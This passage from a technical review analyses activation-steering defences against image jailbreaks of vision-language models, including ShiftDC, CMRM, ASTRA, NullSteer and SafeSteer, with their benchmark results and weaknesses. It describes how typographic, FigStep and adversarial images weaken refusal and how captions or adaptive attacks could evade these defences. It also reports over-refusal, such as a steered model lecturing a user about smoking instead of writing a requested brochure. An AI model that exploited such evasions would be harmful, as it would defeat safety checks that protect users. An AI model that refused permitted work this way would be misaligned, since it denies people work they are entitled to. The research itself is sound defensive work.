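The last token's activation also reflects what the model is about to write. Harmless text requests usually get answers and harmful ones usually get refusals, so $s$ also separates "about to answer" from "about to refuse". If a harmful request succeeded for an unrelated reason, its activation could still move along $s$ as a result of the success, without having caused it. Changing the activation and observing the response is a stronger test of causation.

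### Removing the shift

Let $h_{\text{img}}$ be the last token's activation for a request with its image, and $h_{\text{cap}}$ the activation when a caption replaces the image. ShiftDC measures the modality shift for this particular request and removes only the component along $s$:

$$m = h_{\text{img}} - h_{\text{cap}} \qquad h' = h_{\text{img}} - \frac{m \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

Taking the dot product of $h'$ with $s$ gives

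$$h' \cdot s = h_{\text{img}} \cdot s - m \cdot s = h_{\text{cap}} \cdot s$$

The corrected activation therefore has the same safety coordinate (its position along $s$) as the captioned, text-only request, but keeps the image's contribution in every other direction. For example, if $s$ = (2,0), the caption gives (−3,1) and the image gives (1,5), then the shift from caption to image is (4,4) and its component along $s$ is (4,0). Subtracting that component from the image's activation gives the corrected activation, (−3,5).

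This also means that the correction doesn't help when the caption omits the harm. If an image shows instructions for breaking into an account and the caption mentions only a person at a laptop, the correction moves the activation to a position that looks harmless. ShiftDC includes the user's request in the captioning prompt, which should make the caption less likely to omit relevant details. Still, an attacker could look for images that the model can act on but describes in harmless terms.

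Each query also needs two extra passes, one to generate a whole caption word by word and one to process the captioned request. On MM-SafetyBench, the average time per response rose from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds, an increase of about three quarters, although Zou and colleagues call the effect slight.

The correction may go further than the equation suggests. Renovamen's official code on GitHub saves the image and caption activations before steering, then corrects layers 10 to 31 in its example run. Each layer builds on the previous layer's activation, so the corrections can accumulate if the code subtracts the saved shift at every layer. In the toy case, a second subtraction would move the first coordinate from −3 to −7, further towards harmful than the caption's.

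Attack success was lowest when the correction started in the middle layers and highest when it covered all 32 layers. Zou and colleagues suggest that early layers don't yet have a clear safety direction.

### Results on image jailbreaks

ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on FigStep from 62.4% to 8.5%. On typographic MM-SafetyBench images, the rate fell from 69.3% to 39.7%. The remaining 39.7% looks like a much weaker result, but it comes mostly from five scenarios in which the model rarely refuses even without an image. These cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. The last two columns below are averages over the per-scenario results:

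| Input | All 13 scenarios | Eight clearly harmful scenarios | Five political or advice scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.2% | 22% | 92% |
| Generated picture | 45.4% → 38.0% | 18% → 8% | 90% → 86% |
| Typographic image | 69.3% → 39.7% | 53% → 10% | 96% → 88% |
| Picture and typography | 70.5% → 43.6% | 53% → 10% | 98% → 97% |

This pattern fits the purpose of ShiftDC. The method is meant to restore the refusals that the decoder would give to text, so it can do little where the decoder doesn't refuse text either.

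The results with generated pictures fit this explanation less well. If any image moved the activation towards harmless and this caused compliance, the pictures should raise attack success above the text-only rate. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they lowered it slightly, from 49.2% to 45.4%. *MM-SafetyBench*, however, reported a rise with generated pictures in 10 of the 13 scenarios for the same model, so the result may depend on the set-up. The model may also often fail to work out the harmful request from a picture alone, and so give an answer that counts as safe.

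Another weakness is the scoring. Zou and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any keyword from a list that included "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", but also "However", "illegal" and "important to note". A model could explain how to pick a lock, add that doing so may be illegal, and still count as having refused. Steering that only made the model add more warnings would therefore appear to reduce attack success. Gibberish would usually contain none of the keywords and so count as a successful attack, which might explain part of the poor result when ShiftDC corrected every layer.

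ShiftDC hardly changed the models' ordinary abilities. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.4 on MM-Vet with ShiftDC and 30.5 without it, and its MME perception score stayed at 1,507.4. Zou and colleagues also asked each model whether harmless requests were harmful. Across three datasets and four models, ShiftDC never raised the share of false alarms by more than 1.6 percentage points. But these datasets contain everyday image questions, which are a weak test of over-refusal.

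The intervention is good evidence that an activation's position along $s$ affects refusal, but weaker evidence that the image's shift along $s$ caused the original failure. A push towards "harmful" can produce refusals whatever caused the failure, and Arditi and colleagues made text-only models refuse harmless requests in a similar way. ShiftDC's small effect on harmless requests counts in its favour, since a general push towards refusal would have affected them too. A comparison with equally large changes in random directions would help, especially since a random vector also reduced unsafe answers in the L2S experiment. A comparison with the caption alone would also help, because the margin between ShiftDC and ECSO, a defence that replaces the image with its caption, is small on the typographic images, where ECSO reached 43.0%.

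### Removing more of the image's effect

CMRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, starts from the same idea but doesn't single out a safety direction. It compares the activation for the query alone with the activation for the same query plus a meaningless image, such as a blank one:

$$h' = h_{\text{img}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

(The paper's final formula has a minus sign where its derivation and stated aim require a plus.) At a strength of 1, CMRM subtracts everything that the presence of an image adds, while the specific content of the real image should remain. In the toy case, suppose the query alone gives (−3,1) and the query with a blank image gives (0,3). CMRM then moves (1,5) to (−2,3), whereas ShiftDC moved it to (−3,5). CMRM also changes the second coordinate, which may carry information the model needs to understand the image.

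Liu and colleagues tried two versions. One computes the difference separately for each query, which requires extra passes through the model. The other takes the first principal component of the differences over a set of examples and reuses it for every query. On VLSafe, the shared vector reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 61.5% to 5.4%, and the individual vectors reduced it to 3.2%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of general ability, fell from 68.0% to 65.9% with the shared vector and to 66.1% with the individual vectors.

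Some of the results with blank test images are close to guaranteed, because $h_{\text{img}}$ then equals $h_{\text{blank}}$ and the individual correction at a strength of 1 returns $h_{\text{text}}$. The results with real images are more informative. They show that, at least for these models, the shift measured with a meaningless image also accounts for much of the weakening of refusal caused by photographs.

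CMRM and ShiftDC handle different attacks. CMRM's tests use requests whose text is already harmful, so restoring the text-only behaviour restores refusal. In a FigStep attack, the text query is harmless and the harmful content is in the image. Removing the effect of a blank image would not by itself give the decoder any information about that content, but ShiftDC's caption can put the image's words into text. CMRM's advantage is that it doesn't depend on a caption, which could be wrong.

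Liu and colleagues found that CMRM needed to correct nearly all the decoder's layers. On VLSafe, 4.3% of answers were unsafe when it corrected all 32 layers, compared with 16.9% when it corrected only layers 5 to 24. ShiftDC did worst when it corrected all the layers, so the best layers for correcting one kind of shift may not be the best for the other. At a strength of 2, CMRM pushed activations well past those for text and damaged the answers.

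### Tests by other researchers

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They counted an attack as successful only if at least two of three checks (a keyword search and two safety classifiers) flagged the answer as harmful. Each request's text was openly harmful, and the attack results below are for typographic images. HADES and RedTeam2K are two other collections of harmful requests.

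| Steering | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 79.6% | 37.6% | 32.1 | 1,755 |
| ShiftDC | 65.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% | 30.0 | 1,573 |
| CMRM | 71.4% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 15.3 | 680 |

ShiftDC's improvement on MM-SafetyBench persisted under stricter scoring, but it was much smaller on the other two collections. ShiftDC also lowered the MME score by about a tenth, whereas Zou and colleagues had found no loss. CMRM did much worse than in its own paper and cut both measures of general ability by more than half. Wei and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may not have found the best settings for ShiftDC or CMRM. Even so, their results cast doubt on earlier reports that the two methods have no side effects.

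Wei and colleagues also dispute the explanation behind ShiftDC. In most of their experiments, Zou and colleagues replaced requests that named the activity with vaguer text, such as "Demonstrate how to perform this activity", so the failure to refuse could come from the wording rather than the image. When Wei and colleagues kept the text openly harmful, probes on the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B almost perfectly separated harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's activations still encode the harm, but that the image prevents this from leading to a refusal.

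Both explanations may be right about different attacks. When the harm is visible only in the image, the model may well miss it. Zou and colleagues support this with a test that asked models directly whether a request was harmful, in which ShiftDC raised accuracy on image inputs to about the level for text. When the user states the request plainly in the text, missing the harm is a much less plausible explanation.

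Another experiment challenges the fourth premise more directly. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) took the average modality shift, removed its component along a refusal direction computed from text, and subtracted the rest from the activations. This subtraction doesn't change the refusal coordinate at that layer, but attack success generally fell anyway. Later layers moved the activations towards refusal, more strongly for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The part of the shift that ShiftDC deliberately preserves therefore seems to weaken refusal too. However, the two studies define their directions differently. Guo and colleagues compare refused harmful text with answered harmful text, so what they subtract could still include some movement along the safety direction $s$.

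The same study tested ShiftDC on three newer models that accept audio as well as images, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from 76.8% to 46.3% on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 69.8% to 57.6% on MiniCPM-o-4.5 and from 58.1% to 26.9% on Qwen3-Omni-30B. The method therefore also works on models newer than LLaVA-1.5 and its contemporaries. However, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a demanding set of image questions, fell from 50.0% to 40.4%.

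Many newer models don't share LLaVA-1.5's weakness to blank images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that five of ten models refused more than 90% of openly harmful text requests whether the image was harmful, blank or missing. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% when a harmful image accompanied the text. In about half of the cases where the model switched from refusing to complying, it referred to the image before complying, so the image's content probably mattered as well as its presence.

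In some models, a blank image instead strengthens refusal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached one to harmless requests that sound dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% and GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. The blank image also lowered attack success on harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues measured only the models' answers, not their activations. If the image moves the activations towards refusal, ShiftDC would move them back to where the caption puts them, which could reduce over-refusal but also make some harmful requests succeed.

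## Correcting only the inputs that look harmful

A steering vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse some harmless ones, because the same vector is applied to every input. Luo, Yang and colleagues measured this in *DACO* on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests whose images tend to trigger refusals. The unsteered model refused 9% of the requests. Adding vectors for desirable concepts and subtracting vectors for undesirable ones on every input raised this to 18%. In one request, the user wanted a brochure presenting a beach as a family getaway, and the image happened to show cigarettes. The steered model lectured the user about smoking instead of writing the brochure.

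Researchers have tried three remedies. A projection gate measures how far an activation points along a harm direction and corrects it only if the result is positive. In its simplest form,

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max(0,\ h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

If $\hat v$ is (1,0) and $\alpha$ is 1, the activation (3,2) becomes (0,2), while (−1,2) stays unchanged. A classifier gate uses a separately trained network to estimate the probability that the input is harmful, and sets the steering strength accordingly. A null-space constraint restricts the correction so that it is zero for harmless activations, without classifying the input.

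### A harm direction taken from images

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) presented ASTRA in *Steering Away from Harm*. It is a projection gate designed to protect VLMs from adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to make the model comply with harmful requests. They derived the harm direction from images because directions derived from text gave weaker protection in their tests.

They started with 16 adversarial images and looked for the parts of each image that contribute most to compliance. They hid random sets of image tokens 96 times and measured how likely the model was to begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". They then used Lasso to fit a linear model that predicts this likelihood from which tokens are visible. Lasso sets most of the weights to zero, which is necessary because 96 trials can't determine a separate effect for each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens.

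The 15 tokens with the largest weights are the ones that appear to help the attack most. The harm direction compares each image with a copy in which these tokens are hidden:

$$v = \text{mean}\big(h(\text{adversarial image}) - h(\text{same image, 15 tokens hidden})\big)$$

Wang and colleagues recorded these activations at the last token of an empty prompt, so the direction wouldn't depend on the wording of particular requests.

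The selection of tokens made a large difference. On Qwen2-VL, with the smallest of four perturbation sizes, ASTRA reduced the attack success rate to 6.1%. A direction computed by comparing the whole adversarial image with an empty one reduced it only to 46.8%. That direction also encodes whatever the picture shows, such as a lizard, which is unrelated to harm.

### The reference mean

ASTRA corrects the activations of generated tokens at one middle layer:

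$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\big(0,\ \|h\|\cos(h - h_0,\ v)\big)\,\hat v$$

Here $h_0$ is the reference mean, the average activation over a set of ordinary inputs. When $h - h_0$ points away from the harm direction, the cosine is negative and the activation stays the same.

The gate subtracts a reference mean because activations often cluster far from the origin, so they point in roughly the same direction. Suppose the harm direction is (1,0) and ordinary activations cluster around (10,10). A harmless input gives (9,11) and a harmful one gives (12,11). Their cosines with the harm direction are 0.63 and 0.74, so a gate without a reference mean treats them almost alike. Subtracting (10,10) leaves (−1,1) and (2,1), with cosines of −0.71 and 0.89, and the gate corrects only the harmful input.

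A gate without a reference mean can also fail by not correcting inputs that need it. If the cluster lies around (−10,10) instead, both cosines are negative and neither input gets a correction. Something like this may have happened on Qwen2-VL. When attackers could change the image without limit, attack success was 76.4% with no defence, 72.7% with a gate that had no reference mean, and 15.5% with the full method.

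Steering along a random direction left attack success at 76.4%, even with the reference mean. This control is weaker than it looks, because a random direction has a cosine close to zero with almost any activation, so the gate hardly steers the activation at all. Steering equally strongly in a random direction would be a better test.

The gate doesn't fully protect harmless inputs either. If their activations spread evenly around the reference mean, about half have a positive cosine and receive some correction. ASTRA uses strengths from 5 to 15, although a strength of 1 already removes the whole component in the simple formula above. At a strength of 7, a cosine of only 0.02 moves an activation by 14% of its length.

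The choice of ordinary inputs therefore matters too. Wang and colleagues computed the reference mean from 21 photographs, each paired with the question "What is the image about?" That mean is the centre of the model's image descriptions, which may not be the centre of its answers to arithmetic problems or yes/no questions. If those answers cluster slightly to the harmful side of $h_0$, the gate opens for nearly all of them.

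### ASTRA's results

With unlimited perturbation, ASTRA lowered MiniGPT-4's attack success rate from 53.64% to 9.09% on 110 harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also gave the models offensive text to continue and scored the toxicity of the output with a classifier. The results for ordinary images in this table are without ASTRA:

| Measure | Model | Ordinary image | Adversarial image | Adversarial image with ASTRA |
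|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | MiniGPT-4 | 24.6% | 53.6% | 9.1% |
| Attack success | Qwen2-VL | 0.0% | 76.4% | 15.5% |
| Attack success | LLaVA-1.5 | 13.6% | 53.6% | 12.4% |
| Toxicity | MiniGPT-4 | 30.7% | 52.1% | 4.5% |
| Toxicity | Qwen2-VL | 38.5% | 53.4% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | LLaVA-1.5 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 25.1% |

ASTRA lowered toxicity on all three models far below the level for an ordinary image, so it must suppress output unrelated to the attack as well as cancel the effect of the adversarial image. Two printed examples show one way this can happen. In one, the user asks for a plan to manipulate stock prices, and the steered model describes a lizard in the picture instead. In the other, the model breaks off an offensive sentence and describes a lizard. A judge that looks for harmful content counts both replies as safe.

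Wang and colleagues checked the quality of replies to attacks by measuring perplexity, which is low when text is predictable. Low perplexity doesn't show that the model responded to the request, because a fluent description of a lizard is also predictable text.

In its own tests, ASTRA did little damage to performance on harmless tasks. LLaVA-1.5 lost about two points on MM-Vet, and Qwen2-VL lost half a point. Scores on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, changed by less than one point on every model. The over-refusal test used 250 safe prompts from XSTest that merely sound dangerous. The share of prompts answered stayed at 87.6% for MiniGPT-4 and rose from 98.0% to 98.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 73.6% to 74.0% for Qwen2-VL. These prompts suit the test, but the scoring only searched for refusal phrases, so an irrelevant description of a picture would have counted as an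 answer.

To test transfer, Wang and colleagues took a direction from images with the smallest perturbation and used it against attacks of other kinds. The first three rows below are the MM-SafetyBench formats, with 80 requests each:

| Attack | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 13.8% → 3.8% | 20.0% → 11.3% | 18.8% → 8.8% |
| Typographic image | 43.8% → 11.3% | 38.8% → 33.8% | 22.5% → 6.3% |
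| Picture and typography | 43.3% → 8.8% | 61.3% → 40.0% | 55.0% → 25.0% |
| Attack in text only | 58.2% → 9.1% | 81.8% → 30.9% | 92.7% → 14.6% |

The direction came entirely from images, yet it also worked against text attacks, which suggests that it represents something about compliance in general and not just the traces of a perturbation. But it transferred poorly on Qwen2-VL when the image contained written instructions. The drop from 38.8% to 33.8% is a difference of four requests.

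Attackers who know about ASTRA and design their images to defeat it regain some of their success, and on Qwen2-VL they regain most of it. All three models are still harder to attack with ASTRA than without it.

### Larger losses in other tests

Two later papers tested ASTRA as a baseline, and both found more damage to ordinary abilities. They are Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, and Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, which introduces a method called SPO-VLM. These are the MM-Vet scores:

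| Tests reported for | Model | Without ASTRA | With ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | MiniGPT-4-13B | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| ASTRA | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32.6 | 30.6 |
| ASTRA | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.1 | 48.7 |
| SafeSteer | MiniGPT-4-7B | 23.3 | 19.7 |
| SafeSteer | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.1 | 25.3 |
| SafeSteer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 50.1 |
| SPO-VLM | MiniGPT-4-13B | 32.6 | 17.7 |
| SPO-VLM | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28.6 | 14.9 |

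The SPO-VLM paper also lists MM-Vet scores for Qwen2-VL, but they match the ASTRA paper's to the second decimal place, so they are probably not a new measurement. The SPO-VLM paper reports that the model's MME score fell from 1,630 to 685.

Both papers propose competing methods, and their experiments may not show ASTRA at its best. The unsteered scores for MiniGPT-4-13B also differ by 13 points between two papers, so their test conditions must have differed. Still, the SPO-VLM experiments used ASTRA's published layers and its published strengths for adversarial images, and the losses on two models are too large to dismiss. These losses are consistent with the concern about the reference mean, since MME's yes/no questions have little in common with the image descriptions used to compute $h_0$.

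ASTRA's protection also varied between models. Zeng and colleagues measured attack success over eight kinds of input and found that ASTRA lowered the average from 62.8% to 9.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. For MiniGPT-4-7B, averaging their individual results gives about 24% without ASTRA and 22.5% with it. On that model, ASTRA changed the number of successful attacks using FigStep's images of written instructions by only one in 40 requests.

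### Corrections that vanish on harmless activations

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, try to guarantee by algebra that steering leaves harmless inputs alone. Their method, NullSteer, calculates the correction from the activation itself, using two matrices:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,M P h$$

To build $P$, they record the activations of a number of harmless inputs as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. These columns span a subspace, which contains every activation that is a weighted sum of the recorded ones. $P$ removes the part of an activation that lies in this subspace and keeps the rest, so

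$$P H_b = 0$$

$M$ then maps what is left to a correction towards refusal. If an activation lies entirely in the harmless subspace, nothing is left, so the correction is zero for any $M$ and any steering strength.

Suppose two harmless activations are (2,0) and (4,0), $M$ turns (0,1) into (−2,1), and the strength is 1. The harmless activations span the horizontal axis, so $P$ sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second. If a harmful input has activation (3,2), $P$ projects it to (0,2). The correction is then (−4,2), which moves the activation to (−1,4). A harmless input with activation (7,0) projects to (0,0), so it doesn't move, even though it wasn't one of the examples.

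In practice, Zhu and colleagues find $P$ from the square matrix $H_b H_b^{\top}$, whose size doesn't grow with the number of examples. This works because both matrices have the same null space, meaning the set of directions perpendicular to every harmless example. If $H_b H_b^{\top} x = 0$, then

$$0 = x^{\top} H_b H_b^{\top} x = \|H_b^{\top} x\|^2$$

so $x$ is perpendicular to every column of $H_b$. Zhu and colleagues take the eigenvectors of the square matrix with zero or nearly zero eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $U$, and set $P = UU^{\top}$.

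They choose $M$ by least squares. If the columns of $H_m$ are activations from harmful inputs, the objective is

$$\|M P H_m - R\|^2 + \mu\,\|M P\|^2 + \beta\,\|M P H_m - V\|^2$$

The first term makes the corrections resemble $R$, a set of activations recorded during refusals. The second keeps the corrections small. The third is meant to suppress $V$, harm directions found by hiding image tokens much as ASTRA does.

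The published mathematics has two slips here. As written, the third term pulls the corrections towards the harm directions, the opposite of its purpose, so $V$ needs a minus sign. The printed solution also doesn't minimise the objective. With $X = P H_m$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$M = (R + \beta V)\,X^{\top}\big((1+\beta)\,XX^{\top} + \mu P\big)^{+}$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse. The paper has $XX^{\top} + (\mu + \beta)P$ inside the brackets. Neither slip affects the guarantee for harmless activations, which holds for any $M$, but the code may not do quite what the paper describes.

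### Harmless inputs outside the sample

The guarantee covers only activations within the sampled subspace. Suppose a user asks how to sharpen the kitchen knife in a picture, and the activation is (3,1). Projection leaves (0,1), so NullSteer moves the activation by (−2,1), part of the way towards refusal.

Adding this question to the harmless examples would leave it unchanged, but would also stop NullSteer from correcting the harmful input at (3,2), because (2,0) and (3,1) together span the whole plane and $P$ becomes zero everywhere. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the trade-off is more gradual, but each linearly independent harmless example still removes one direction in which the method could correct harm. With more examples than dimensions, usually no exact null space is left. Treating nearly zero eigenvalues as zero avoids this problem but makes the guarantee approximate.

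Zhu and colleagues report that scores on harmless tasks stop improving at about eight harmless examples. Eight activations span at most eight of the 5,120 dimensions in a 13-billion-parameter model such as MiniGPT-4-13B, so nearly every new harmless activation will have a component outside that subspace, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

Yet NullSteer largely preserves performance on harmless tasks. The MM-Vet score rose from 19.4 to 21.1 on MiniGPT-4, stayed at about 49 on Qwen2-VL and fell from 32.6 to 31.2 on LLaVA-1.5. All three models also answered a slightly larger share of the safe XSTest prompts.

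The formula for $M$ explains better than the guarantee why a new harmless input can get little correction. The factor $X^{\top}$ means that $M$ produces no correction along any direction perpendicular to all the projected harmful examples. Zhu and colleagues used 96 of these examples, so $M$ responds to at most 96 directions out of thousands. A new harmless input gets little correction if whatever distinguishes it from the harmless examples has little in common with the harmful ones. This is a sensible gate, but it depends on the examples just as ASTRA's does. It is likely to work worst on harmless questions about dangerous subjects, which share much of their content with harmful requests.

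With unlimited perturbation, NullSteer's attack success rates are 7.3% on MiniGPT-4, 13.3% on Qwen2-VL and 10.3% on LLaVA-1.5. Each is about two percentage points below ASTRA's, or around two answers out of 110 requests. The results for the other defences match those in ASTRA's paper exactly, so Zhu and colleagues probably copied them instead of running all the methods side by side. NullSteer shares ASTRA's weakness to typographic images on Qwen2-VL, where 32.5% of attacks still succeed.

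### Letting a classifier decide

SafeSteer, the method of Zeng and colleagues, determines whether to intervene separately from which direction to steer in. For each input, it runs the model with and without a general safety instruction and takes the difference in activations as a raw steering vector. Because this vector also includes changes unrelated to safety, Zeng and colleagues collect raw vectors from many inputs in advance and use singular value decomposition to find the five directions that account for most of their variation. SafeSteer then amplifies the part of each new vector within these five directions and weakens the rest.

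A small classifier reads the last token's activations in several late layers and estimates the probability $p$ that the input is harmful. This sets the strength:

$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,(2p - 1)$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the strength is $0.8\,\alpha_0$. If $p$ is 0.3, it is $-0.4\,\alpha_0$, so SafeSteer pushes the model away from the safety direction to get a more informative answer. If the classifier mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, SafeSteer therefore pushes the model in the wrong direction. When $p$ is above one half, SafeSteer also starts the model's answer with a safety prefix.

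Zeng and colleagues added the components one at a time on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Version | Attack success | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.8% | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 21.2% | 9.2 |
| Prefix only when the classifier detects harm | 21.2% | 27.8 |
| With raw steering vector | 13.4% | 28.0 |
| With denoised steering vector | 10.9% | 29.7 |
| With strength that varies with $p$ | 5.9% | 29.8 |

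The second and third rows show most clearly what a gate can do. With the gate, the protection is the same, but the model recovers almost all of its ordinary ability. However, the classifier in this comparison switches a text prefix on and off, not a steering vector. The gated prefix also accounts for 73% of the total reduction in attack success, so it contributes more to SafeSteer's headline result than steering does.

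Given a random harmful input and a random harmless one, the classifier assigns the harmful one a higher probability of being harmful more than 99% of the time. But all the harmless inputs in this test came from MM-Vet, whose questions about charts, signs and everyday scenes look nothing like jailbreaks, so a classifier could do very well by recognising the style of an attack. We don't know how often it would block the question about the kitchen knife.

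### Better directions

SPO-VLM improves the steering direction but still applies it to every input. Wu and colleagues start with a weighted sum of three difference-in-means vectors, taken from different sets of harmful and offensive prompts. They then adjust this vector by reinforcement learning, with rewards for non-toxic answers and for agreement between the image and its caption. The model's weights stay fixed. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, attack success on a set of harmful requests fell from 36.8% to 4.4%, but the MM-Vet score also fell, from 28.6 to 20.2. Optimising the vector alone evidently doesn't prevent steering every input from damaging ordinary answers on that model.

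DACO gets closer to a gate by breaking activations down into concepts. Luo and colleagues first compute directions for about 15,000 concepts, such as "violence" and "cheesecake", from more than 400,000 image-caption pairs. These directions are the starting point for a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. At run time, DACO removes the contributions of undesirable directions and adds a fixed amount of each desirable one. The removal changes nothing when an activation contains no undesirable concepts, but the addition is the same on every input, so the method is only partly gated. On MOSSBench, it refused 11% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for the unsteered model and 18% for plain vector addition.

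A third approach keeps separate harmful subspaces for images and text. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, call theirs CARE. For each modality, they look for directions $u$ along which harmful activations vary much more than harmless ones, which means making this ratio large:

$$\frac{u^{\top} C_m u}{u^{\top} C_b u}$$

$C_m$ and $C_b$ are the covariance matrices of the harmful and harmless activations. CARE removes the component along these directions and replaces it with a fraction of the average harmless component. It does this separately for each modality, then combines the two results using a weight that depends on how much each correction changes the activation.

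Because each covariance matrix measures variation around its own group's mean, a shift common to all harmful inputs doesn't affect the ratio. CARE can therefore miss the kind of shift that a difference in means is designed to find. Even so, Fu and colleagues report that CARE lowered attack success on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision from 25–40% to below 10%, with a loss of 2–8% on general tasks.

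## Visual concepts steered with vectors taken from text

ASTRA derives its harm direction from images, ShiftDC derives its safety direction from text, and CARE keeps separate directions for images and text. Twenty example sentences take a few minutes to write, but pairs of images that differ in a single property are much harder to make. If text-derived directions work on images, researchers could also reuse many of the vectors they have already computed for text-only models.

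But "work on images" can mean three things:

- Similarity: the text-derived direction for a concept points roughly the same way as the image-derived one.
- Effect: adding the text-derived direction at the image tokens changes the model's answer as intended.
- Benefit: the change makes the answers more accurate.

A text direction can be identical to the image direction for the same concept and still have no effect when added to the image tokens. After the decoder's last layer, for example, only the final token's vector determines the next word, so changing the image tokens there does nothing. A vector can also have a strong effect without any benefit. One that makes a model call every car red would make it misstate the color of most cars.

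### Twenty sentences per concept

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could help PaliGemma2 (3B and 10B) and Idefics3-8B understand images. They computed the vectors in the text-only language models from which these VLMs were built. The vectors therefore had to remain effective after the models' later training on images, and to work on images even though they came from text.

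The vectors taken from text covered four concepts: spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities. Every concept had 20 sentences, each with one marked word, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table". The mean shift method takes the difference between the mean activations of the marked words and those of the other words in the same sentences.

For spatial relations, the resulting vector separates words about position from other words, but it doesn't separate left from right. Steering with it can at most make position more prominent, without indicating where anything is. The vector probably also encodes some grammatical information, since many words for spatial relations are prepositions.

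Gan and colleagues compared mean shift with two other ways of finding a direction. One trains a linear probe to tell marked words from other words. The other takes the directions in existing sparse autoencoders that respond most strongly to the marked words, has a language model (o3-mini) discard the irrelevant ones, and averages the rest.

Gan and colleagues first showed an effect on a plain yellow-orange image. They took a direction for "red" from a sparse autoencoder trained on the text-only Gemma 2 and added it to PaliGemma2-10B's image tokens at layer 20. At low strengths, yellow-orange remained the most likely answer. The probability of "orange" peaked at a strength of 50, and beyond 75 "red" became the most likely answer. In a forum post, they describe this as changing the model's visual perception as well as its text output.

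The stop at orange is suggestive, because a vector that only promoted the word "red" might have moved the answer straight from yellow-orange to red. But a direction for "red" could also raise the scores of related words, including "orange". A better test would show two coloured objects, steer the image tokens of only one, and ask about both. Either way, the image wasn't red, so the demonstration shows that steering can change the answer but not that it can improve it.

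### Eleven more correct answers

To look for a benefit, Gan and colleagues used questions on spatial relations and counting from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual reasoning. They chose the layer and strength on 500 to 600 questions and tested on 150 others. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote 30 instructions for each concept, and they kept the one that did best on the first set of questions. These are the accuracies with mean shift:

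| Task | Model | Unsteered | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| Spatial | PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Spatial | Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |
| Counting | PaliGemma2-3B | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Counting | PaliGemma2-10B | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
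| Counting | Idefics3-8B | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |

With 150 questions, one answer is worth 0.67 points. The largest gain for PaliGemma2-3B, from 76.0% to 83.3%, is therefore a rise from 114 correct answers to 125. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{150} + \frac{0.833 \times 0.167}{150}} \approx 0.046$$

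The 95% interval would then run from about −2 to +16 points, which includes no gain at all.

This is too pessimistic, because the model answered the same questions both times. The strength of the evidence depends on how many answers steering corrected and how many it spoiled, but the accuracies give only the difference, which is 11. If steering corrected 11 and spoiled none, the chance of a result this lopsided without a real effect is about 0.1%. If it corrected 19 and spoiled 8, the chance is about 5%. This result was also the best of nine combinations of method and tokens for that model, so it probably overstates the effect somewhat.

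It is more reassuring that mean shift on the text tokens improved spatial answers on all three models, with gains of 11, 6 and 10 answers. On the image tokens, it gained 4 answers on the first model, lost 1 on the second and gained 5 on the third. The CV-Bench evidence that adding a text-derived direction at the image tokens improves spatial answers is therefore a net gain of eight answers out of 450. In counting, mean shift gained no more than four answers on any model.

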